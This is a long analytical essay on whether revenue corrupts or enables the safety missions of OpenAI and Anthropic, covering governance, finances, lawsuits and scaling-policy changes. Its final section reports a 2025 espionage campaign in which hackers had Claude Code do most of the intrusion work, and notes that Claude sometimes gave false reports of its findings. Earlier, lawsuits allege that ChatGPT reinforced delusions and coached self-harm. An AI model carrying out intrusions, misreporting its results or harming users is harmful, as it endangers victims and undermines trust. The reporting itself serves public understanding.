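In 2025, OpenAI's economists and the Harvard economist David Deming wrote *How People Use ChatGPT*, a study of what people did with the chatbot. The researchers didn't read anyone's messages. Software removed personal details, language models sorted the messages into categories, and the researchers saw only the results. OpenAI puts the total at 1.5 million conversations, while the HBS AI Institute describes a representative sample of about 1.1 million from May 2024 to June 2025.

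Summaries of the study by eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document* (2025) and Search Engine Land's *1.5 million chats reveal who uses ChatGPT and why* add these figures:

- More than 700 million people used ChatGPT each week by July 2025. They sent over 2.5 billion messages a day, or about 25 a week each.
- About 30 percent of the chats were for work, and other use was growing faster.
- Most conversations were about everyday tasks such as writing, finding information and getting practical guidance.
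- In January 2024, 37 percent of users had typically feminine names. By July 2025, 52 percent did.

Chatterji and colleagues also found that use was growing faster in lower-income countries. This is good evidence of reach, and it fits OpenAI's 2020 prediction that a hosted service would serve more people than published weights would, because few of those 700 million users could have run a large model themselves.

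Some of OpenAI's other evidence is weaker. In its June 2026 policy agenda, OpenAI says that more of its users earn under $100,000 than over it, "mirroring the broader global workforce". Most of the world's workers earn far less than $100,000, so the same would be true of nearly any product with hundreds of millions of users worldwide.

The study doesn't measure whether ChatGPT benefits its users. People who return to a free service every week presumably get something from it, and economists often treat repeated use as a sign of value. But classifying a message as a request for medical guidance doesn't show whether the answer was right, whether the person followed it, or whether they would otherwise have seen a doctor. To measure the benefit, researchers would have to compare users with similar people who had no access. The study also leaves out effects on people who don't use ChatGPT, such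 as teachers who mark essays it wrote. It covers only the consumer product, although businesses now bring in more than half of OpenAI's revenue.

OpenAI's prices also count in its favor. ChatGPT has a free version, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that OpenAI has made "aggressive price cuts" in its effort to catch up with Anthropic. Customers gain from lower prices whatever the motive. This may be the best argument for commerce, because a lab that could ignore its mission statement may still have to share the benefits of AI to compete with a rival. But OpenAI loses money, so its investors are paying part of the customers' bill and may not want to do so forever.

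### How investors removed the profit cap

OpenAI's leaders had considered making it an ordinary business long before ChatGPT. In 2017, according to documents that Florida later cited in a lawsuit, one of them wrote that "maybe we should just flip to a for-profit". The capped-profit company of 2019, which the nonprofit controlled, was a compromise. According to PPC Land's summary of Florida's complaint, investors could get back at most a hundred times what they put in. Any returns beyond the caps would go to the nonprofit.

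A hundredfold return is so large that the cap would make no difference to most companies. It mattered to OpenAI because its mission concerned AGI, which might be worth more than any business in history if it arrived. In that case, the cap would reserve the largest gains for the public.

As OpenAI grew more valuable, new investors objected to the caps. In late 2024 it raised $6.6 billion on terms that would turn the money into debt unless the company restructured, according to *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026). The Japanese investor SoftBank then committed $40 billion, half of which, according to Florida's complaint, depended on OpenAI lifting the caps by early 2026. OpenAI removed them in October 2025.

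This is fairly direct evidence that money changed the organisation. The investors asked for and got a larger share of the benefits that OpenAI had promised to all of humanity, though they weren't asking it to skip safety tests.

### What the OpenAI Foundation still controls

OpenAI had first planned to go further and end the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review in October 2024, and she and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pressed OpenAI to change the plan. A group of nonprofits, foundations and labor leaders also petitioned Bonta to protect the charity's assets. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI accused them of "serious misconceptions", but it agreed that year to leave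 the nonprofit in charge.

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, came out of the restructuring with 26 percent of the new public benefit corporation. Microsoft had 27 percent, and employees and other investors had the rest. Gioino describes this as the Foundation giving up 74 percent of its control, which confuses ownership with control. The Foundation also holds a special class of shares, Class N, and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out what comes with them and what else OpenAI agreed to:

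- Only the Foundation's board can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them.
- The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, sell itself or create new shares that vote on directors, apart from some shares for acquisitions.
- On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not the financial interests of stockholders.
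- A safety committee of the Foundation's board can halt the release of a model, even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit it.
- The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or of the company's mission.
- The company must report publicly on its progress toward the mission at least once a year.

The rule on safety and security is stricter than the ordinary balancing test for public benefit corporations. The nonprofit also gives the public a legal representative it would otherwise lack. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a Delaware nonprofit, and the beneficiaries of OpenAI's nonprofit are "all of humanity".

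The stricter rule applies only to safety issues, which the memorandum doesn't define. A model that could help build a weapon clearly qualifies. It is less clear whether advertising does, or a change that makes the chatbot more flattering and harder to stop using. Where the rule doesn't apply, the directors can weigh the stockholders' interests as usual. The Foundation's board may also give up its Class N shares one day, and California has a right to notice but no veto.

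Critics doubt that the Foundation will use its powers. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that its control is "illusory", because nothing shows that the nonprofit has ever made the business follow its values. That is slightly unfair, since the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman in November 2023. It had the legal power to do so, but most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. The two boards can also have mostly the same members, since OpenAI promised Delaware only that, within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors would not sit on the company's board.

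### The mission's wording and Musk's lawsuit

Each year the nonprofit described its mission on a tax form. Gioino compared the versions, and three promises disappeared along the way.

| Tax years | On money | On safety | On sharing its work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2017 | "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" | Wants to help build "safe AI technology" | Wants to "openly share our plans and capabilities" |
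| 2018–2021 | The same | Still mentions "safe AI technology" | Nothing |
| 2022–2023 | The same | AI that "safely benefits humanity" | Nothing |
| 2024 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

Most of the criticism has been about the missing word "safely". Its removal probably has little legal effect, because OpenAI's agreement with California refers to the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, not to the tax form. Jennings's office describes that mission as including the "safe development and distribution" of AGI. The deletion of the words about money is better evidence of how OpenAI had changed. Those words had been out of date since at least 2019, when OpenAI started taking investors' money, so deleting them made the form more accurate.

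Musk challenged the change in court. He had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, and he accused Altman and others of turning a charity into a moneymaking business behind his back. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, nine jurors in Oakland rejected his claims because he had missed a three-year deadline for suing (Fortune, 2026). The jury was only advisory, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict. She said so much evidence supported it that she had been ready to dismiss the case "on the spot".

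OpenAI won, but the court didn't rule on whether it had betrayed its founding purpose. The verdict form covered only the deadline, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026) reports. Musk said he would appeal. The conditions set by the two attorneys general have therefore done more than the trial to determine what OpenAI owes the public.

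### Advertising and losses

In February 2026, OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT. Altman had earlier called the idea "unsettling" and a "last resort" (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). By August, OpenAI said advertising was bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year.

Advertising can serve the mission by helping to pay for people who can't afford a subscription, but it also gives OpenAI a reason to keep them talking. Most conversations with ChatGPT have nothing to do with work, and people who ask a chatbot for advice about their lives may tell it things that advertisers would like to know. So far the sums are small. A billion dollars is about 2 percent of OpenAI's annualized revenue of $50 billion at the end of September. Advertising would have to grow to pay for much of the free access, and that growth would increase the temptation to keep people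 talking.

The losses are much larger than anything advertising has earned. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, gives figures for two quarters of 2026:

| | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $6.7 billion | $10 billion |
| Adjusted operating loss | $10.1 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Loss per dollar of revenue | $1.50 | $1.09 |

The adjusted loss leaves out some costs. The biggest is pay in shares, which came to $2.6 billion in the third quarter, according to *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界. With that included, OpenAI lost about $13.5 billion in the quarter.

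Sales then stalled. In *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, Forlini (2026) reports that annualized revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November, some 20 percent below the company's target. Annualized revenue is usually a recent period's revenue scaled up to a year, but companies can calculate it in different ways. OpenAI had told investors in September that the figure was $70 billion, but a month later reported about $50 billion.

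OpenAI isn't about to run out of money. It has about $130 billion on its balance sheet, a source told Forlini, and expects to burn through $45 billion in 2026. But it was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round and has postponed its stock market listing until 2027.

These figures complicate OpenAI's 2020 argument that sales would pay for research and safety work. So far sales have covered less than half of its costs, and investors have covered the rest because they expect sales to grow enormously. OpenAI therefore has to please both customers and investors, and the investors got the profit cap removed. OpenAI would find it harder to delay a product for safety reasons than a company that covered its own costs, because it would have to explain the delay to investors whose money it needs.

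### When the product harms its users

On 14 October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws. Iowa accused ChatGPT of giving dangerous medical advice, encouraging paranoia and coaching people to hurt others or kill themselves, while pretending to be compassionate. Arizona said ChatGPT encouraged teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discouraged them from telling their parents or friends. According to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026), the states put ChatGPT's share of the American chatbot market at nearly half. That figure complicates the argument that wide access spreads power, because so many people have gained access through a single company.

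The states' central complaint is that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging to win users' trust, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). They argue that the chatbot then abused this trust by reinforcing delusions and even helping to plan mass shootings. If they are right, usage figures are even weaker evidence of benefit, because some people return to ChatGPT for the qualities that harm them.

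Florida had already sued in June. It accused OpenAI of suppressing internal safety warnings, and its attorney general, James Uthmeier, said at a press conference that OpenAI and Altman had "chosen profit over public safety", according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026). A coalition of state attorneys general began investigating the company that month, and dozens of private plaintiffs have also sued it.

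OpenAI answered that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many rivals lack, and that no system can be perfect. ChatGPT is for people aged 13 and over, and those under 18 need a parent's permission. In August OpenAI introduced a version for teenagers with stronger safeguards and parental controls. It said that nearly nine in ten teenage users use ChatGPT for learning, information, building skills or getting things done, and that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on it. It also called for rules covering the whole industry, "not just one company".

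The average is a poor measure of use among the people the states are worried about. If 99 percent of teenagers spent 12 minutes a day on ChatGPT and 1 percent spent five hours, the average would still be just under 15 minutes. Even if ChatGPT seriously harmed only one in 10,000 of its 700 million weekly users, that would be 70,000 people. Nobody has established the real rate, and the states' accusations are unproven. A fair estimate would also count people ChatGPT talked out of hurting themselves or told to see a doctor in time.

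Much of this alleged harm comes from ordinary use rather than misuse. Someone who asks for help with planning a shooting is misusing the model, but a lonely teenager who comes to rely on it is an ordinary customer. Vetting customers, which was OpenAI's main protection in 2020, wouldn't have helped that teenager. Because OpenAI runs the model on its own computers, it can add a safeguard for every user at once. But a change that protects vulnerable users may also make the product less engaging, and then the company has to choose between protecting them and keeping the product engaging.

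### Does revenue corrupt the mission or make it possible?

OpenAI removed its profit caps when investors asked, stopped describing itself as free from financial pressure and introduced the advertising that Altman had called a last resort. People who think money has corrupted OpenAI can cite these changes, which all favored revenue or investors. But the changes were to promises about money, and they don't show that OpenAI released a model it believed to be unsafe. Florida's claim about suppressed warnings comes closest to alleging that, and the state still has to prove it.

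OpenAI's defenders reply that a lab without revenue has no influence on how AI turns out, since others will build it anyway. The figures support them. The nonprofit raised roughly $135 million in donations in its early years, which would last about a day at the rate OpenAI expected to burn cash in 2026. A charity on that budget could publish good research and advise governments, but it could not train a leading model or decide what safeguards hundreds of millions of people use.

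This reply can justify almost anything. Whatever raises revenue also raises influence, so there is never a good moment to give up revenue for the mission, even though the influence was supposed to serve the mission. OpenAI set a limit in its 2018 Charter, promising to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and to start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Desmarais notes that Altman's 2026 principles don't mention this promise. It hasn't formally lapsed, because OpenAI assured both attorneys general that the company would use the Charter's principles to carry out the mission. But it is hard to imagine a company that investors value at $1.25 trillion standing aside for a rival, and Altman and Pachocki themselves write that the incentives of commercial and national competition are "hard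 to escape".

The defenders are right that OpenAI needs money, but its history gives little reason to trust it to limit its pursuit of money. The Foundation controls the company today largely because two attorneys general objected to the plan to end that control. Outside pressure will change again if OpenAI goes public in 2027, because stockholders will be able to sue more easily over how its directors balance profit against the public benefit. While the company is private, they need 2 percent of its shares, worth about $25 billion, to sue. Once it is listed, $2 million worth will be enough. Some may sue to make OpenAI take its mission more seriously, but most people buy shares to make money.

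## Anthropic's case for selling AI to make it safer

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei. Several former employees told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the founders left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly and couldn't be trusted with such a powerful technology. Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product. By the third quarter of 2026 it was taking in more money than OpenAI, and on 19 November it listed on the Nasdaq. It ended its first day of trading worth about $1.76 trillion, though its value soon fell closer to $1 trillion. On the day of the listing, more than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco headquarters, including Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September over safety.

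### The argument, premise by premise

OpenAI's leaders argue that getting AI to everyone is most of the mission. Anthropic values wide use too, but its main argument for commerce is that sales give a careful lab influence over how everyone else builds AI. The argument has four premises:

1. Powerful AI is coming whether or not Anthropic builds it.
2. Research on making AI safe needs the most capable models, because some dangers don't appear in weaker ones.
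3. Those models cost far more than donors will give, so the lab has to sell products and attract investors.
4. A lab that succeeds commercially can change how its competitors behave and what governments require.

The fourth premise, which Dario Amodei calls the "race to the top", is that if Anthropic adopts a safeguard and still wins customers, its rivals can no longer say that the safeguard is unaffordable. Amodei defended this premise in October 2026 in a long reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He wrote that the approach works far better when the company setting the example is "at the frontier", because other companies don't have to imitate a lab that customers ignore.

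The argument also depends on the premise that Anthropic's presence in the AI race removes more danger than it adds, which the company states less often.

### Which premise each critic denies

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, writing as So8res (2026), questions the first premise in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*. Lab leaders say that they can't stop AI development but can race more safely than their competitors. So8res isn't sure whether it is moral to build a dangerous technology for that reason, but holds that anyone who does must also do everything possible to "change the circumstances". He argues that Amodei falls short of this standard. When Anderson Cooper asked Amodei in a September interview whether he believed AI could kill all humans, Amodei changed the subject, and came closest to answering when he said that the chance of things going wrong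 was "not all that high".

Amodei has published an essay calling for the industry to pace the development of the most advanced AI, so he doesn't hold that the race is unstoppable. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the company's stock-market filing that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own and do the rest only if the whole industry does. The first premise is therefore only that no single lab can stop the race. Governments still could, and the protesters in San Francisco wanted them to do so by banning recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more powerful AI without human direction.

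Fewer people dispute the second premise. Outsiders can do some safety research through an API or on open-weight models, but they can't watch a leading model during training. Mowshowitz questions how much the research will achieve. He thinks Anthropic is a great company if the problems of AI safety are hard but within reach of its methods. If the problems are well beyond those methods, "things look rather grim for everyone", and better access to models won't help enough.

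Hardly anyone disputes the third premise. Anthropic's operating expenses in the third quarter of 2026 were about 130 times what OpenAI's nonprofit raised from donors in its early years. Some of that money went on serving customers, which a pure research lab wouldn't have to do, but training a leading model still costs more than any charity could afford. Lévesque, a law professor who compared the labs for the research institute AI Now, accepts that they need vast sums but draws the opposite conclusion from Anthropic's. She doubts that a company under such financial pressure has the right incentives to put humanity first when doing so is expensive.

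The evidence on the fourth premise is mixed. In Anthropic's favor, Amodei says the company played a key role in passing SB 53, California's 2025 law on the safety of advanced AI, and argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. Anthropic has also used its money to influence policy, giving $40 million to Public First Action, a group that promotes AI safeguards, on condition that none of it was spent on elections (Anthropic, 2026).

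But a lab that can influence laws can also weaken them. In October 2026 the press obtained a federal AI bill that Anthropic had drafted and shown to a few congressional offices. Calvin objected that it would override significant parts of state law and make it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered that the draft turned ideas the company had promoted for months into legal language and left out some things the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, was unconvinced, arguing that a company that circulates a bill is telling Congress what it would settle for. Amodei later conceded that Anthropic could have handled it better.

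Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that Anthropic is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". He added that many researchers he knows consider it the company most likely to "get everyone killed". The second remark is hearsay, but it reflects the most serious charge against Anthropic, that another rich and talented competitor makes all the labs develop AI faster.

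Calvin's evidence for this charge includes deals for $500 billion worth of computing power, an in-house team designing chips, and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. He also noted that Claude now "leads" 26 percent of Anthropic's AI development tasks. Amodei replied that these were ordinary business and came before his call to pace the industry. This is a better defense against the accusation of hypocrisy than against the charge about speed, because ordinary business at a leading lab makes the race go faster. Mowshowitz interprets the stock-market filing to mean that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals if the plan fails.

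Suppose, to use invented numbers, that Anthropic's example leads every lab to take more care and cuts the risk of disaster by 10 percent, while the extra competition leaves less time for safety work and raises the risk by 20 percent. The risk is then 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 times the original, so the world would be safer without Anthropic. If the percentages are swapped, the risk is 0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88 times the original, and Anthropic makes everyone safer. Nobody has measured either effect. Measuring them would require knowing what Anthropic's staff, investors and customers would have done if it didn't exist, and many of them would presumably have gone to other labs.

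### What stops Anthropic from drifting

Anthropic's first safeguard is that it is a public benefit corporation. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, explained the difference this makes using the sale of Twitter to Elon Musk in 2022. Twitter was an ordinary corporation, and Musk offered so much more than it seemed to be worth that its directors had to accept, even if they thought him the wrong owner. The directors of a public benefit corporation can turn down such an offer, but they can also accept it, so Anthropic added a second safeguard.

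The Long-Term Benefit Trust consists of five trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. It holds a single special Class T share, which pays nothing and which the trustees can't sell. Its power is to choose directors, and the trustees must use it to serve the company's stated purpose. They also receive advance notice of certain major board decisions, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

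Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the directors elected through the Class T share as a majority of the board. Ortutay's account of the seven seats is less reassuring:

| Seats | Who fills them |
|---|---|
| 3 | The Trust |
| 3 | The other stockholders, with the founders casting 50.1 percent of the votes |
| 1 | The Trust nominates, but a committee of the board must agree, and the founders will probably control that committee |

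The Trust can therefore fill three seats without anyone's permission, one short of a majority. If it wanted to replace the chief executive against the founders' wishes, the founders could block its choice for the seventh seat. Gadinis also pointed out that the trustees have no say in everyday decisions. If they disagree with one, they have to go to the trouble of removing directors, and they may not be able to remove a majority.

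Stockholders may also be able to change or abolish the Trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed to a clause that let a large enough majority of stockholders amend it without the trustees' consent. The post also noted that the company and groups of long-standing stockholders could enforce the trust agreement, but the public could not. In June 2026, before the listing, Fortune (2026) described a paper that rated Anthropic's arrangement above OpenAI's even though a supermajority of investors could end the Trust. According to Mowshowitz, the terms of the listing let the founders overrule the Trust if the employees side with them.

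In practice, the founders are the main protection against impatient investors, who can't outvote them. The Trust provides a second check, but the founders can usually override it. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run the company if enough of them leave. The founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth, which weakens the financial temptation but not their wish to win.

OpenAI's Foundation has greater formal powers than Anthropic's Trust. But Anthropic set up the Trust voluntarily, while OpenAI kept its nonprofit in control under outside pressure.

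Anthropic also plans to give away some of its value by committing 5 percent of its shares to a Public Benefit Fund if stockholders approve, according to its *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). At a company value of $1 trillion, that would be $50 billion. The board may add 2 percent each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. The fund might make large donations to charities or pay groups of people directly, such as workers who lose out to AI. Anthropic owns the fund outright, so it isn't an independent charity, and it grows fastest if Anthropic does.

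### What the stock-market filing shows about money

Lévesque notes from the amended filing that Anthropic had revenue of $33.2 billion and an operating loss of $1.26 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, gives figures for the second and third quarters separately, and subtracting these from the nine-month totals gives the first quarter.

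| 2026 | Revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|
| January–March | about $4.6 billion | loss of about $1.7 billion |
| April–June | $11.6 billion | profit of $974 million |
| July–September | $17 billion | loss of $567 million |
| Nine months | $33.2 billion | loss of $1.26 billion |

Anthropic lost about 4 cents for every dollar of sales over the nine months. It blamed the third-quarter loss mainly on computing power bought at short notice and high prices, and also on $2 billion in charges for matching its employees' donations to charity. Excluding those charges and pay in shares, it made an operating profit of 15 percent of revenue. OpenAI, on its own adjusted measure, lost more than its revenue that quarter. Anthropic's filing also reports a much larger net loss of $23.3 billion for the quarter, mostly because an accounting rule required it to record a loss when the shares underlying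 its convertible notes became more valuable.

Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic has raised $141 billion from investors and still has $131 billion of it, which is good evidence that a lab can pay for advanced AI largely through sales. Unlike OpenAI, a company in that position doesn't need to please its investors every few months to stay in business, so it can more easily turn down a customer.

Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing power and infrastructure, which is 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. It can keep those commitments only if sales continue to grow rapidly, and growth had already slowed from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third. Price cuts and discounts also reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Anthropic could easily afford to delay a new model for safety reasons today, but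 a delay would be more dangerous for the company once the computing bills come due.

### Three decisions where money and mission pulled apart

Sarah Kreps, who studied GPT-2's effect on readers in 2019 and now directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the "real test" of a public benefit company comes when the benefit requires a sacrifice. Amodei says Anthropic has passed that test repeatedly. His examples include applying strict filters to biological questions, supporting limits on chip exports and withholding Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview from general sale. He wrote that these "far outweigh" the failings Calvin listed, though he accepted that a cynic could find a selfish motive for each decision.

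**Chinese-controlled customers.** In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to any company more than half owned by firms based in China or other countries it doesn't serve, wherever the company operates. Amodei later put the lost revenue at several hundred million dollars. The figure is Anthropic's own, but losing that much was a sacrifice for a company that took in $1.4 billion that quarter, though by the third quarter of 2026 it took in $300 million in less than two days.

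The bar also suited Anthropic because it made Claude harder for Chinese competitors to distil. The customers Anthropic turned away could use Chinese models instead, so the decision probably limited their access to Claude more than their access to AI in general.

The US Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, had a contract with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. In early 2026 it demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow Claude's use for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. Amodei said that such surveillance threatens democracy and that today's AI isn't reliable enough for such weapons. Officials replied that they had no plans to do either, and that a contractor should not decide what the military may lawfully do.

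When Anthropic held out in late February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the department labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its sales to other military contractors. Anthropic challenged the label in court. The company knew what the government was threatening when it held out, and it risked far more than one contract. Of the three decisions, this is the best evidence that Anthropic will accept a serious loss for a principle.

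The dispute hurt Anthropic less than it could have, and it clearly didn't ruin the business. Revenue more than doubled in the following quarter, and a reputation for standing up to the government may even have attracted customers. The refusal also didn't keep AI out of the military. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department, which it said contained similar limits.

**The Responsible Scaling Policy.** In the same week, Anthropic backed away from a commitment it had set for itself in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy, first published in 2023, linked each level of dangerous ability in a model to safeguards that had to be ready first, and Anthropic would pause if they weren't. It was the best example of the race to the top, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon published similar frameworks.

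Version 3 came out in February 2026. Calvin said it abandoned Anthropic's "unilateral commitments to slow or stop" when the company can't give enough assurance about risk. He also accused Anthropic of being the first lab to write a second, weaker document, a "frontier compliance framework" with no binding rules on how it uses models internally. Amodei defended both changes as necessary for flexibility. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, had said in February that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while its competitors moved ahead rapidly.

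A lab that pauses while less careful rivals continue may make the world more dangerous. But Anthropic knew about its rivals in 2023, and a promise to pause alone only matters when others don't pause. If their carelessness justifies dropping the promise, then they are influencing Anthropic, which is the opposite of a race to the top. The revision doesn't prove that Anthropic acted for money, but the company gave up a restriction on its future products and has presented nothing equally binding in its place. Outsiders can learn more about its models from the risk reports it publishes, but publishing them doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop.

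Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic's sacrifices were substantial, suspects that in several cases "legitimate other consideration" forced its decisions in ways the public can't see. If so, even the decisions that look principled are weaker evidence of what Anthropic will do next time.

### How Anthropic measures its own success

Anthropic has promised to publish a report on its public benefit every year, which is more than the law requires. The first of these, Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), ends with a commentary from the Trust and assesses the company's progress under five headings, or "pillars". The web page for Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* defines success for each:

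- **Technical safety:** developers can build and release powerful AI without severe, irreversible harm.
- **Universal practice:** AI developers everywhere work safely, and both industry norms and regulation keep them to it.
- **Democracy and stability:** democracies lead in AI and use it to serve the public and promote peace.
- **Prosperity:** AI brings unprecedented growth that lets every person pursue a good life.
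- **Shared benefits:** AI's benefits and opportunities reach people everywhere.

This is a clear improvement on the one-line mission because it commits Anthropic to goals that sales alone can't meet. But the definitions contain no numbers or dates, and they describe the state of the whole world. If democracies lead in AI in 2030, Anthropic may have contributed a great deal or nothing. The third goal is also unusually convenient for an American AI company, since the company's own commercial success counts towards that goal.

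Daniela Amodei's foreword gives more concrete results. With Claude's help, the World Health Organization's Africa office produces its situation report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour instead of up to a day. People defending computer systems have used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious security flaws in widely used software. In Burkina Faso, dashboards that Claude built from clinic registers showed that more than 6,000 women had come for prenatal care but only 1,762 had given birth with a health worker present.

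These examples are better evidence than a count of users because each involves a specific task and somebody who benefited. They still don't show the final benefit, since a security flaw stays dangerous until someone repairs it, and a faster report saves lives only if people act sooner. The company also chose these successes itself, so they can't be weighed against the harm its models did elsewhere.

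None of the five definitions covers the main criticism of Anthropic, that it speeds up the AI race. Anthropic could meet all its goals for prosperity and shared benefits and still leave the world less time to solve the problems in the first pillar. Kreps worries that people in Silicon Valley are so sure they are doing good that they "might not even ask the right questions", in Ortutay's paraphrase. It would be difficult to measure how much sooner competitors release their models because of Anthropic's releases, but its critics would find that measure more informative than another year of good examples.

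### AI Now's comparison of the three companies

In a study for AI Now, published on the day of Anthropic's listing, Lévesque treats the labs' legal forms as something like a natural experiment, comparing how Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are structured with what they did. If legal form mattered, companies with stronger commitments on paper should behave differently from Google, and OpenAI's behavior should have changed as its form did.

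She finds that they converge. Each company starts from the idea that AI is too important to leave to corporate incentives and ends up following the market. Lévesque (2026), announcing the study in *Coming Soon*, adds that stock-market listings will further weaken the incentive to put the mission first but also give activists new tools, such as shareholder campaigns and securities disclosure rules. Gadinis likewise expects the public to learn much more about Anthropic now that investors can ask it questions.

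A comparison of three companies can't separate the effect of legal form from the effects of their other differences. The companies also compete with one another, so their behavior might converge because they copy each other, regardless of what their investors want. The study includes no lab free of financial pressure, since no such lab has built a leading model.

OpenAI's removal of its profit caps fits Lévesque's conclusion almost perfectly, and Anthropic's revision of its scaling policy fits it fairly well, though Anthropic blamed its competitors rather than its investors. Anthropic's decisions to bar Chinese-controlled customers and to refuse the Department of War's terms don't fit. Anthropic gave up revenue in the first case and risked much more in the second, so these companies don't always settle conflicts in favor of financial interest.

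Her narrower claim, that corporate structure alone doesn't force a company to keep to its mission, is better supported. Anthropic's charter didn't require it to refuse the department, and a board could have defended accepting the terms under the same law. Amodei and his colleagues chose to refuse, and they were also in charge when the company dropped its promise to pause. The Trust's formal powers didn't prevent either decision.

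## The hacking campaign run through Claude Code in 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that hackers were using Claude Code to break into companies and government agencies. Claude Code is a tool for software developers in which the Claude model writes and runs code with little supervision. The case tests OpenAI's 2020 argument that a company can notice and stop misuse of a model it keeps on its own computers. Anthropic did both, but only after the hackers had stolen data.

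### What Anthropic reported

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It broke into only a handful of them, though some news coverage mistakenly reported 30 break-ins.

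People picked the targets, and Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work. Anthropic wrote in an announcement that people had to step in at perhaps four to six critical points per hacking campaign, for example to approve the move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them.

Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, testified about the case in December 2025. He estimated that Claude did the work of a ten-person team managed by one operator, according to the hearing transcript, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). His estimate fits the top of Anthropic's range, because people who do a tenth of the work each get through ten times as much as before, while those who do a fifth get through five times as much.

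The percentages leave out the work people did to build the system that fed Claude its tasks. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called this the hardest part. The operators also had to check Claude's results, because it sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a secret discovery. They relied mostly on freely available security tools, and Graham told Congress that the campaign produced no fundamentally new methods of attack. Claude mainly let a group that already knew how to hack work faster and at a larger scale.

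### What outside experts doubted

Anthropic named no victims and published none of the technical traces that other organisations could use to check whether the same group had attacked them. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report contained no actionable intelligence and that defenders could already detect the techniques it described. Klein replied that Anthropic was sharing the traces privately with companies and research labs. A column in SC Media pointed out that major disclosures of state espionage usually come with statements from the victims and analysis by independent researchers.

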